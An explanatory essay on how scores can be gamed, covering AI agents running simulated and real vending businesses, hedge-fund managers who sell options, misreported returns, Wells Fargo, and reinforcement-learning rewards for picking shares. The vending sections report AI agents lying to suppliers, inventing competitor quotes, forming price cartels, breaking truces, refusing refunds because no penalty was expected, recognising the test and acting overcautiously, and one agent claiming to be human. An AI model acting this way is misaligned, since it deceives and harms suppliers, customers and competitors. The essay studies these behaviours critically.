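Users can also change their habits without leaving. Suppose a search engine shows more advertisements and clicks rise by 6 percent. If the extra advertisements are poor, users may learn to ignore all advertisements, which Google researchers call ads blindness. If users become 8 percent less likely to click on any advertisement, total clicks end up about 2.5 percent lower than at the start. A short test would have measured only the initial rise, making the change look like an improvement.

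Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, developed experiments to measure this learning on Google's search pages. They found that it depends on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked on, including the pages the ads lead to. They then built a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from early measurements, so Google doesn't have to wait for users to adapt before every decision. Partly because of such studies, Google halved the search advertising it showed on mobile devices. The model assumes that users will learn in the future much as they did in the experiments.

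## Testing AI agents in simulated and real businesses

A developer can compare AI agents by having each one run the same simulated shop for a year, repeated as often as the budget allows. One widely reported test of this kind is *Vending-Bench 2* from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that also puts AI agents in charge of real shops.

### One vending machine, one simulated year

Each agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders goods by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would use up its $500 in 250 days. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

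Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or advertise one deal and deliver another. Deliveries can arrive late, a reliable supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand a refund at any time. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the money in the agent's bank account at the end, and the leaderboard shows the average of five runs.

Andon Labs ran three newer models six times each for *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The latest scores come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The table shows selected models, each running its vending machine alone.

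| Model | Average final balance | Spread between runs | Date of figure (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – | 15 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | 23 September |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – | 24 September |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | 23 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | 23 September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | 24 September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – | 15 November |
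| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | 23 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – | 24 September |

The spread could be the standard deviation of single runs or the standard error of the average. With five runs each, Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is about 4.1 standard errors if the spread is a standard deviation, but only 1.8 if it is a standard error. The $245 between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 could easily be luck in either case. Luck can't explain the gap between Astra and Grok 4.3, an older model that averaged $35, losing most of its starting money.

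The balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

The best models earn far less than the simulator seems to allow. Epoch AI's description of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The best score so far is 26 percent of that. Andon Labs calculated the estimate by assuming about $206 a day for 302 days, so it doesn't show that an actual shopkeeper would do as well.

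### What the simulator rewards and leaves out

Andon Labs finds that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy goods cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Weaker models fail at simple parts of the job. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6. The model also paid one supplier before getting an order specification, and the supplier turned out to be out of business.

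These skills are useful in a real shop too, but the simulator covers only part of a shopkeeper's work. The agent runs one machine at a site someone else chose, so it never decides where to open or whom to hire. It doesn't have to persuade anyone in person, and no one has to physically move stock. The main factors that determine sales don't include how the agent treated earlier customers, so refusing a refund may not reduce its later sales.

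The scoring rule also gives agents no reason to keep stock, suppliers or customers past the end of the year, whereas a real shopkeeper who expects to open again in January has reasons to keep all three. Suppose one agent finishes with $12,000 in the bank and $1,500 worth of fresh stock, while another finishes with $12,100 and an empty machine. The second scores higher, though a buyer would probably pay more for the first business.

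A model may also recognise the test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did, according to 新智元. It recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales react to price). A trading model that remembers the prices in a backtest poses a similar problem, but Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. It suspected that failed suppliers and customer complaints were traps, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods.

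Andon Labs attributes the poor result only partly to this caution, and the model also had trouble keeping track of what it had done. But the case makes the score harder to interpret, because an agent that believes its suppliers are imaginary may take fewer risks than it would in a real shop, or may lie more freely since it thinks nobody can be hurt. Running the simulation more times would make the average more precise but wouldn't show how the agent would behave outside the simulation.

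### Several agents at the same location

Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version of Vending-Bench. Several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. When each model ran a machine alone, however, Opus 5 made about $1,560 more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

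Press accounts sometimes confuse results from agents running alone with results from agents competing. Opus 5 earned its record $11,182 with no rivals, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says it earned the money in a year of competition, partly by breaking agreements with rivals.

The article's figures on broken agreements and refunds do describe the Arena. Over six runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also fabricated competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

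That comparison is weaker evidence for the benefits of honesty than it seems. If both sums cover all six runs, GPT-5.6 Sol spent about $109 per run on refunds, or 1.5 percent of its final balance. Refunds cost so little that an agent paying them could win even if they brought it no benefit.

The agents also had little reason to expect punishment. Andon Labs told agents in its solo test that they would be judged "solely" on their bank account balance at the end of the year. In the Arena, agents could complain to management, but TechRepublic reports that every message got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes), since it saw no clear penalty.

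### Does misconduct pay?

Claude Opus 4.8 is the main example for those who think it does. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that it found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in several earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often. It also made less money than Opus 4.7.

A single lie can be profitable. In one run that Andon Labs describes, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, but the supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. An agent that sold 3,000 sodas a year would save $1,050. Andon Labs counts such a statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

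Other models have done well without lying. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer who asked, whereas Opus 4.7 paid no refunds. However, GPT-5.5 did join price cartels. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and had the highest solo score until Gemini 4 Carbon passed it. Misconduct has not always brought success. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Fable 5 lied about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. It was the only one of three models in its Arena games to initiate price collusion. Yet it underperformed on Vending-Bench, according to Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news.

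In the latest Arena games, by contrast, GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it had never paid for, and won three of four against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Those two also lied, and none of the three colluded. If the three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of four games about a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's average balance of $10,530, compared with about $8,000 for each of the others, is better evidence of its ability and is consistent with the solo results.

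None of these cases isolates the effect of misconduct, because the models also differ in ability. Opus 4.8 also did worse than its predecessors on Blueprint-Bench 2, which the company lists among its robot tests, and honesty towards suppliers can't be the reason there. According to a post collected by Backlist, Anthropic, which develops Claude, gives weak robustness against adversarial agents as one reason for Opus 4.8's lower vending score. In the Arena, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, while Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. But Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when running a machine alone, where refusing to collude can't explain the difference because there was nobody to collude with.

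A better test would run the same model with and without an instruction to be honest. Instructions seem to affect conduct. TechRepublic cites another benchmark in which telling AI managers not to use coercion reduced their worst behaviour. If the results of single vending runs had a standard deviation of $1,500, an 80 percent chance of detecting a $1,000 effect would require about 36 runs of each version. At the fees above, that would cost about $7,500 with GPT-6 Sol. The result would still apply only to a simulator with weak enforcement. A real supplier may stop selling to a customer who lies, and a court can fine a cartel far more than it earned.

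### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, a test with real goods and customers. In its first phase, a Claude model named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Claudius sold engraved tungsten cubes, let employees talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's report on the first phase shows that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

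In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, in which it switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and customers, added a second agent as chief executive, and opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became much rarer. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Because the company changed the models, tools and rules together, the improvement doesn't show how much better the newer models were.

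Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar pair of agents in their newsroom, where customers tried to defeat them. Futurism reported that the agents started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters manipulated the shop's agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

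A real test can therefore be informative even with a single location, since one giveaway is enough to prove that customers can talk an agent into ruinous losses. Going 100 days without such an incident proves much less, because the chance of one on any given day could still be about 3 percent.

Andon Labs has also placed machines in other companies' offices. By August 2025 it had seven, with total sales of more than $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. People helped with ordering and did physical work such as restocking, for a fee, when an agent asked. A fair calculation of an agent's profit has to deduct the real cost of this help, since a shop can look profitable only because it pays too little for human labor.

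### A shop and a café

The startup's largest experiment so far is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells snacks, candles and books. An agent called Luna manages the shop and its two human employees. Observer reports that Luna runs on a Claude model and that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave the agent $100,000 and a corporate credit card.

If the goods cost the shop half their selling price, it needs $15,000 in monthly sales just to cover the rent, before paying wages. In September 2026, a reporter for the news site SFGATE visited and found no customers, and Slashdot's headline for the story described the shop as "losing money fast". One visit is weak evidence about sales, but heavy losses would be unsurprising with such a rent.

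It would be hard to say how much of any loss was Luna's fault, because the founders chose the location and agreed to the rent. If the rent were $3,000 a month, the same decisions would lose $4,500 less each month. The shop also attracts visitors and press coverage because an AI agent manages it. This helps sales, but the advantage wouldn't last if every shop on the street had an AI manager. The founders told Observer that they opened the shop to find out what Luna can and can't handle, rather than to make money from retail.

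The company also has a café. Distill Intelligence credits an agent called Mona, apparently the café's manager, with 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, very roughly $4,500. Mona also closed business deals and accepted a loss on one event for publicity. Sales alone don't show whether a café makes money. The loss on the event could have been a sensible investment or a mistake, and it's impossible to tell which without knowing whether the publicity brought in customers later.

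To find out whether Luna is better than a human manager, the owners could let each run the same shop in randomly chosen weeks. Suppose weekly sales have a standard deviation of 20 percent, and one manager sells 10 percent more on average than the other. The owners would need about 63 weeks under each manager, or nearly two and a half years of the three-year lease, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The managers would also affect each other's results, because stock bought by one would still be on the shelves when the other took over.

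Comparing the prices Luna pays with those an experienced buyer could get would give a result sooner. A shop buys hundreds of items in a few months, and the owners could ask the buyer to get a price for each one before Luna orders it. This would test only Luna's buying, but high rent or a week of bad weather wouldn't distort the result.

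## How the score can be raised without skill

Vending agents that broke agreements with their rivals could raise their scores without running a better shop. Fund managers and executives can improve their results without skill by taking a risk that has not yet led to a loss, reporting flattering values for assets that nobody else prices, or bringing forward profit from later years.

### A fair bet that looks like skill

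Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show how a manager without skill can copy a skilled manager's record without knowing how she invests. Suppose Ruth beats cash by 10 percent every year. Leo has no skill, but he runs a $100 million fund and can sell options. Each option pays its buyer a fixed sum if a share index falls below a certain level by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. Once a year, Leo does the following:

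- He picks a level that the index has a 1 in 11 chance of falling below.
- He sells options that would pay out $110 million in total. A fair price for them is a eleventh of that, or $10 million.
- He now has $110 million, enough to cover the payout. If the index stays above the level, he keeps the money and has made 10 percent. If it falls below, he pays out everything and the fund is empty.

On average Leo ends the year with 10/11 of $110 million, which is the $100 million he started with, so his true alpha is zero. But his chance of outperforming five years in a row is (10/11)⁵, or 62 percent, and his chance of doing so ten years in a row is 39 percent. About 636 of 1,024 managers like Leo would beat the index five years in a row, compared with about 32 of 1,024 managers with an even chance of beating it each year.

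Evidence of skill builds up very slowly as a record gets longer. *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young, 2012) gives the example of an investor who starts with even odds that a manager is skilled and then sees her beat the market by 8 percent every year. An unskilled manager could copy t years of this with probability 1/1.08ᵗ, so the investor needs about 38 unbroken years to be 95 percent sure that the manager is skilled. Using a t-statistic, the investor would wrongly reach that confidence much sooner, because an unskilled manager's copied returns barely vary until a loss happens.

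As Foster and Young point out, Leo may sincerely believe that he can outsmart the market. His investors lose just as much as they would if he were dishonest.

### Why changing the fee doesn't keep Leo out

Many hedge funds charge "two and twenty", meaning 2 percent of the fund each year plus 20 percent of any gain above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculate what this would pay over ten years on a fund that starts with $100 million, if cash earns 5 percent a year. Ruth would receive more than $80 million. Leo would receive more than $40 million on average, even counting the cases in which his fund fails. They then consider several ways to change the contract:

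- A high-water mark allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. Leo's fund reaches a new peak every year until it fails, so the rule never costs him a bonus.
- The investors could hold back the bonus for ten years. If Leo's fund survives, it has grown to $352 million and he receives $43.3 million. Foster and Young call this the expected payment, but it leaves out the 61 percent chance of failure. Including that gives about $16.7 million, on top of his yearly fees.
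- The investors could make Leo put his own money in the fund. His money would then be in the same fair bet, which costs him nothing on average.
- They could also make him pay a penalty if the fund fails.

The penalty looks most promising, but it deters Ruth as much as Leo. Suppose that each of them must deposit $10 million for a year and loses it if the fund fails. Ruth never loses her deposit, but she could have earned $1 million above cash by investing it herself, so she wants a fee of more than $1 million. Leo receives the fee with probability 10/11 and loses the deposit with probability 1/11. In millions of dollars, his average gain is

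(10 × fee − 10) ÷ 11,

which is also positive only if the fee exceeds $1 million. A larger deposit raises the minimum fee for both of them equally. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the version that Foster and Young published in 2010, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers "solely on the basis of their returns histories".

This argument assumes that Leo cares only about his average gain, but a cautious person might refuse to risk $10 million. Foster and Young reply that he could spread the risk over several funds with independent bets. Investors usually can't subtract one fund's losses from the bonus they owe another. In 2008, for example, the hedge funds studied by Ben-David, Birru and Rossi together lost $147.1 billion before fees but still collected $4.4 billion in incentive fees, according to CAIA, an association for investment professionals.

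The argument also assumes that Ruth can earn 10 percent on any extra money. If she has run out of good investments, as Ben had when his fund grew, tying up $10 million costs her less than $1 million. A contract with a penalty could then attract her and still keep Leo out.

Banks often defer bonuses for three to five years, which does little to discourage this kind of bet. Noe and Young describe a trader who manages $500 million and sells options with a 5 percent chance of wiping him out each year. He beats the market by 5 percent each year he survives, and his bonus is a fifth of the excess return, or $5 million. Over five years, his expected yearly bonuses total about $21.5 million. If the bank instead pays him once, on his compounded excess return after five years, he has a 77 percent chance of receiving about $27.6 million, for an expected payment of $21.4 million.

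### Capital Decimation Partners

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) tested option selling on real prices. Its imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, started with $10 million in January 1992 and repeatedly sold put options on the S&P 500 that lasted up to three months. A put option pays its buyer if the index falls below a set level, here about 7 percent below where the index stood when the option was sold.

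| January 1992 to December 1999 | Imaginary fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

A Sharpe ratio of 1.94 over eight years gives a t-statistic of about 5.5, far above the usual threshold. But the fund followed a rule that needs no talent, and the period didn't include a crash like that of 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20 percent in a day. Selling insurance against crashes can be an honest business, and Lo compares it to catastrophe reinsurance. The seller may make money on average, because buyers pay extra for protection. That profit is a reward for taking on crash risk, not evidence of skill in picking investments.

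Investors could ask to see what the fund owns. A list of put options would reveal the strategy, but Lo's second imaginary fund hides it by trading ordinary shares. It adjusts its holdings so that its gains and losses match those of someone who has sold a put option. In one week, as one stock fell from $40.25 to $36.50, the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. An investor who saw this trade among those in 500 securities might think the manager was just buying bargains.

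A stress test is a better check. The investor asks how much the fund would lose if, say, the market fell 20 percent in a day, including losses on the trades the fund would have to make as prices fell. This shows the size of a possible loss but not how likely it is. Lo calculates that it would take 475 years of data to estimate a true 5 percent annual chance of disaster with a standard error of 1 percentage point.

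A stress test also depends on someone anticipating the right kind of disaster. Institutional Investor's *When a Remarkably Consistent Fund Fails* describes a fund that lost more than 20 percent during the market panic of August 2024, while the S&P 500 lost only 6 percent over several days. The gap between buying and selling prices for S&P 500 options, normally about $1, jumped to $180 before the market opened. A stress test that assumed a 6 percent fall and normal trading would have missed much of the danger.

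Investors can also restrict what a manager may trade. In *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2010) argue that such limits are essential because a manager can otherwise make trades that undo the incentives in her contract. In *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility*, He and Xiong (2008) argue that one reason to give most managers narrow mandates is that broader ones can give them access to assets with rare, large losses. They exempt managers with exceptional talent, but the investor would first have to identify them.

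### Long-Term Capital Management

Hidden risk can also ruin people with real expertise. Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund whose partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. It looked for small price differences between similar securities and borrowed heavily to profit from them. The fund returned more than 40 percent after fees in both 1995 and 1996. By the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own money and had borrowed roughly $25 for every dollar it owned.

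Long-Term Capital Management's many bets, spread over several countries, seemed largely independent. Then Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August 1998, and investors around the world rushed to sell risky assets. The fund lost 44 percent of its capital that month. In September, 14 financial firms took it over and put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a sudden collapse.

Lo uses a simple model to show why past data gave little warning of such losses. Two funds have unrelated returns in normal times, but in one period out of 1,000 the same shock hits both. If the shock has ten times the variance of each fund's own movements, their returns have a correlation of about 0.91 in that period. Over all periods, the correlation is below 0.01.

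The partners had much of their own wealth in the fund and lost most of it, so their stake did not protect the other investors. It's still hard to say how much skill they had. The firms that took over the fund eventually got their money back with a small profit, which suggests that many of the trades were sound but the fund had borrowed too much to survive until those trades paid off. A stress test would have had to account for how other funds with similar positions would act, and nobody outside those funds knew their positions.

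### A measure designed to resist gaming

Some ways of raising a Sharpe ratio don't require a hidden risk of a large loss. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes a manager who has a lucky start to the year and then moves everything into cash. If she beats cash in January and matches it for the next eleven months, her yearly Sharpe ratio is exactly 1, whether she beat it by 1 percent or 20 percent. The investor might have preferred her to keep some money in shares.

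William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch proposed an alternative in 2007. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, gives their formula, which in slightly different notation is

score = ln(average of g^(1−ρ)) ÷ ((1 − ρ) × Δt).

Here g is the fund's growth relative to cash in one period, (1 + return) ÷ (1 + return on cash). Δt is the length of the period in years, and ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Goetzmann and colleagues set ρ to 2 or 3 in their examples. With yearly returns and ρ at 3, the score is the natural logarithm of the average of 1/g² over the years, divided by −2. This is the riskless return above cash that such an investor would find as good as the fund.

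| Record, relative to cash | Sharpe ratio | Score, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent in January, then cash until December | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 percent in January, then cash until December | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 percent a year for four years | infinite | 9.5 |
| The same four years, then a loss of 40 percent | 0 | −9.8 |

The gains and losses in the last row add up to zero, but the score is far below zero because one large loss hurts an investor more than several small gains help. A manager without special information can't expect to raise this score by taking bets like Leo's or by changing the amount of risk partway through the year.

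But "can't expect to" refers to an average over all possible outcomes, and an investor sees only one. If Leo's fund fails, his score is minus infinity. In the 62 percent of cases in which it survives for five years, his score is 9.5 percent, the same as Ruth's, because the formula includes only losses that are in the record.

Even when a record includes losses, the penalty for rare large ones can be small. Maillard finds that at a volatility of 6 percent a month, lowering skewness by 1 increases the deduction for risk by about 3 percent. The deduction is normally about 0.54 percentage points a month, so the increase is only about 0.2 percentage points a year. The penalty is larger for more volatile funds.

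Managers can also raise their scores by reporting smoother returns than they earned, although Rácz says they can't. If cash pays nothing, a fund that gains 10 percent one year and loses 10 percent the next scores −1.5 percent. If the manager instead reports a loss of 0.5 percent in each year, the final value is the same but the score rises to −0.5 percent.

### Values that managers report themselves

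Smoothing is easiest for funds that own assets without a regular market price, such as private loans. Suppose a fund's true monthly returns are +4, −2, +4 and −2 percent. A manager who estimates the assets' values herself could report about 1 percent every month. Investors would see nearly the same total gain with almost no volatility, so the Sharpe ratio would be very high.

In a 2009 study, Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool found signs that hedge funds misreport their returns. The funds reported far more small monthly gains than small losses, with a sharp break at zero. If managers were good at avoiding losses, the break should also appear in funds whose assets are easy to price, but it didn't. It also disappeared in the three months leading up to an audit. Bollen and Pool conclude that some managers avoid reporting losses to attract and keep investors.

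This suggests that audits work mainly when one is due soon. An independent valuer can check the figures every month, but may have to rely on the manager's own information for a loan that hasn't traded in a year. The valuer also can't help with a strategy like Leo's, because his reported gains are real.

Bernard Madoff, whose fraud collapsed in December 2008, invented his returns. According to Noe and Young, he reported about 12 percent a year in good markets and bad, roughly 8 percentage points more than Treasury bonds paid. The returns were attractive but not high enough to arouse much suspicion. He used deposits from new investors to pay those who withdrew money.

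Steady returns can themselves be a warning sign. Rácz describes a "doubt ratio", developed by Brown and colleagues, which is approximately

2 × average return above cash ÷ variance + 1,

with monthly figures. A fund that earns 0.67 percent a month above cash with a volatility of 3 percent has a ratio of about 16. If its volatility were only 0.7 percent, the ratio would be about 270. Brown and colleagues found ratios above 150 at 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of those 34. A high ratio doesn't prove fraud, because an honest market maker such as Virtu can also have very steady profits.

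A more direct check is to ask the independent bank that holds a fund's assets to confirm that they exist. Madoff's investors couldn't do this, because his own firm claimed to hold the assets. The firm had an auditor, but it was a tiny accounting practice that didn't do a real audit, so investors also have to check who the auditor is.

### Profit brought forward

A manager can also raise this year's profit by lowering profit in later years, without reporting anything false. Suppose a chief executive will receive a $500,000 bonus if profit reaches $50 million, and in December she expects $49 million. She postpones $1 million of maintenance, and as a result the company has to spend $2 million on repairs the next year. She gets her bonus, and the company is $1 million worse off, not counting the bonus.

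John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a study published in 2005. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if it meant sacrificing a little value, and 78 percent would give up some value to make earnings smoother. The survey measured what executives said they would do, so it can't show how much value companies lost. But executives seem unlikely to exaggerate their willingness to harm their own companies.

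Fund managers face a similar temptation. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) studies managers who are paid for their Sharpe ratio over a short period. In its simulations, investors suffer a significant loss even when their horizon is not much longer than the manager's.

An audit can catch an executive who records next year's sales as this year's, but it won't stop her from postponing maintenance, because the accounts correctly show that she spent less. Deferring her pay works better than deferring Leo's, because the repair bill is nearly certain to arrive. If the company based her pay on two years of profit, the cost of the repairs would reduce it. But even a five-year deferral may be too short if she cut research that would have led to a product in ten years.

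### Wells Fargo and rules on conduct

In September 2016, the bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million over accounts that its employees had opened without customers' permission. The bank had set aggressive targets for the number of products that staff sold. It first estimated that employees might have opened about 2 million unauthorised accounts, and later raised the figure to 3.5 million. Customers had paid an estimated $2.6 million in fees on the first 2 million, or about $1.30 per account. The accounts earned the bank almost nothing, but they counted towards the targets, and the bank told investors that selling several products to each customer was a sign of its success.

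Wells Fargo already had rules against this and had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years. But it kept the targets, so employees who followed the rules could still get into trouble for selling too little. The bank dropped its product sales goals for branch staff after the scandal.

One solution is to score conduct separately and deny a bonus to anyone who fails, however much they sell. A bank could phone a random sample of customers and ask whether they had wanted their new accounts. If 2 percent of new accounts were unauthorised, 200 calls would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. This check wouldn't catch an employee who talked customers into accepting accounts they didn't need.

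Direct checks matter most for jobs in which good work rarely changes the result. Noe and Young compare an inventor with a bank's risk manager. Suppose hard work costs each of them the equivalent of £10,000 a year. It gives the inventor a 1 percent chance of a valuable invention, and it lets the risk manager prevent a disaster that would otherwise have a 1 percent chance of happening. Each needs a bonus of £1 million to make the effort worthwhile, because the effort raises their chance of getting it by only 1 percentage point. The inventor's employer pays the bonus about once in 100 years, but the bank pays it every year.

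Checking whether the risk manager is doing the work would be far cheaper for the bank. Noe and Young doubt that this is easy, because an outsider may not be able to tell a careful analyst from one who only appears careful.

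## Training a model on returns or sales

Reinforcement learning changes a model so that it produces more of whatever was rewarded, including choices that were only lucky. A bonus affects a manager less directly, because it gives her a reason to raise her score but she can still refuse to cheat for it.

### One training step

Sun and colleagues used their method, Trade-R1, to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to pick Chinese shares. In the simplest version, which rewards only returns, one step works as follows:

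- The model receives a summary of one day's news, market data and public comments. It also receives one of 15 "beliefs", each describing an investing style, such as looking for reliable dividends.
- It writes eight separate answers, each with its reasoning and a list of shares.
- A program calculates what each list earned over the next ten trading days, weighting the companies by market value. It subtracts the return of the CSI 300 index and 0.3 percentage points for the cost of buying and selling.
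- The program subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation.
- The training procedure makes the model slightly more likely to write answers like the above-average ones, and less likely to write answers like the others.

Suppose the eight rewards are 6, 4, 2, 1, 0, 0, −2 and −3 points. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is about 2.8. The best answer gets a training signal of (6 − 1) ÷ 2.8, or about 1.8. An answer that matched the index after costs has a reward of 0 and gets a signal of about −0.4, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it.

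Comparing answers from the same day removes any gain or loss they share, but it doesn't remove differences in exposure to the market. If the market rises 5 percent, shares with a beta of 1.4 should beat shares with a beta of 1 by 2 percentage points. Training then reinforces the riskier choice, even if neither answer shows skill.

### Why more samples add little evidence

The training data covered July 2024 to June 2025, or about 240 trading days. With 15 beliefs each day and eight answers for each belief, there were about 29,000 rewards. But 240 days contain only 24 non-overlapping ten-day windows, and windows that start on consecutive days share nine of their ten days.

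Covering more shares adds some evidence, because one company can win a contract in the same week that another loses one. But many shares rise and fall together. If the luck in any two of a day's 120 answers has a correlation of 0.3, the 120 answers provide about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones. If the model wrote 80 answers per belief instead of eight, the day would have 1,200 answers, but they would still provide only about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones.

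Extra samples help find the answer that would have earned the most in those ten days, but, as with trying more strategies in a backtest, they also make it more likely that the best result was luck.

Training on a year of data can therefore favour the worse of two methods. Suppose that one way of choosing shares is better than another by an average of 0.5 points per window, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. Over a year, or 24 windows, the standard error of the average difference is about 1 point, so the worse method has a 31 percent chance of coming out ahead. The expected t-statistic would reach 1.96 only after about 384 windows, or 16 years.

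### Adding a judge of the reasoning

To reduce the effect of luck, Sun and colleagues had a second language model score each answer's reasoning. This model gives separate scores for whether the news supports the reasoning, whether the chosen shares follow from the reasoning, and whether the shares fit the news. The average of the three scores, s, runs from 0 to 1.

They tested two ways of combining s with the return above the index, r. One adds a fixed bonus for good reasoning:

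reward = r + 2s.

The other scales the return:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) if it isn't.

The table shows both, along with a plain product, r × s, for returns in percentage points.

| r | s | Fixed bonus | Scaled return | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| +4 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| −4 | 0.9 | −2.2 | −4.4 | −3.6 |
| −4 | 0.2 | −3.6 | −7.2 | −0.8 |

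The plain product is flawed because worse reasoning reduces the penalty for a loss. A model trained on it averaged a reasoning score of 0.71 on profitable answers and 0.58 on losing ones. With the scaled return, the average on losing answers was 0.97.

Scaling also encourages gambling when the reasoning is good. At a score of 0.97, it multiplies gains by 1.47 but losses by only 1.03. A bet with an even chance of gaining or losing 10 points then has an average reward of 2.2 points, even though its average return is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group only partly removes this incentive.

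Sun and colleagues argue that a lucky answer will usually get a low score because its reasoning can't justify the profit. That seems too optimistic, because the judge checks whether the reasoning fits the news, and the same news can often support either a good purchase or a bad one.

One of their examples, from a test on US shares, is dated 13 August 2025. Under its assigned belief, the model was to look for distressed companies with new managers and falling debts. The day's briefing listed many quarterly results but no new managers or debt reductions. The model acknowledged this several times in its reasoning but still recommended Webtoon, G. Willi-Food, Antalpha, Caribou Biosciences and CoreWeave, on the grounds that good results or forecasts might be signs of a turnaround. The judge's three questions don't cover whether the shares fit the assigned belief.

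The training data included only Chinese shares, but the same formula can score this answer. CoreWeave was much larger than the other four companies, so suppose it made up 90 percent of the portfolio. If it fell 5 percent relative to the index while the others rose 20 percent, the return would be

0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 20 − 0.3 = −2.8 points.

With a reasoning score of 0.8, the scaled reward would be −2.8 × 1.2, or about −3.4. If the other seven answers earned higher rewards, training would make this one less likely, including the reasoning behind its four successful picks.

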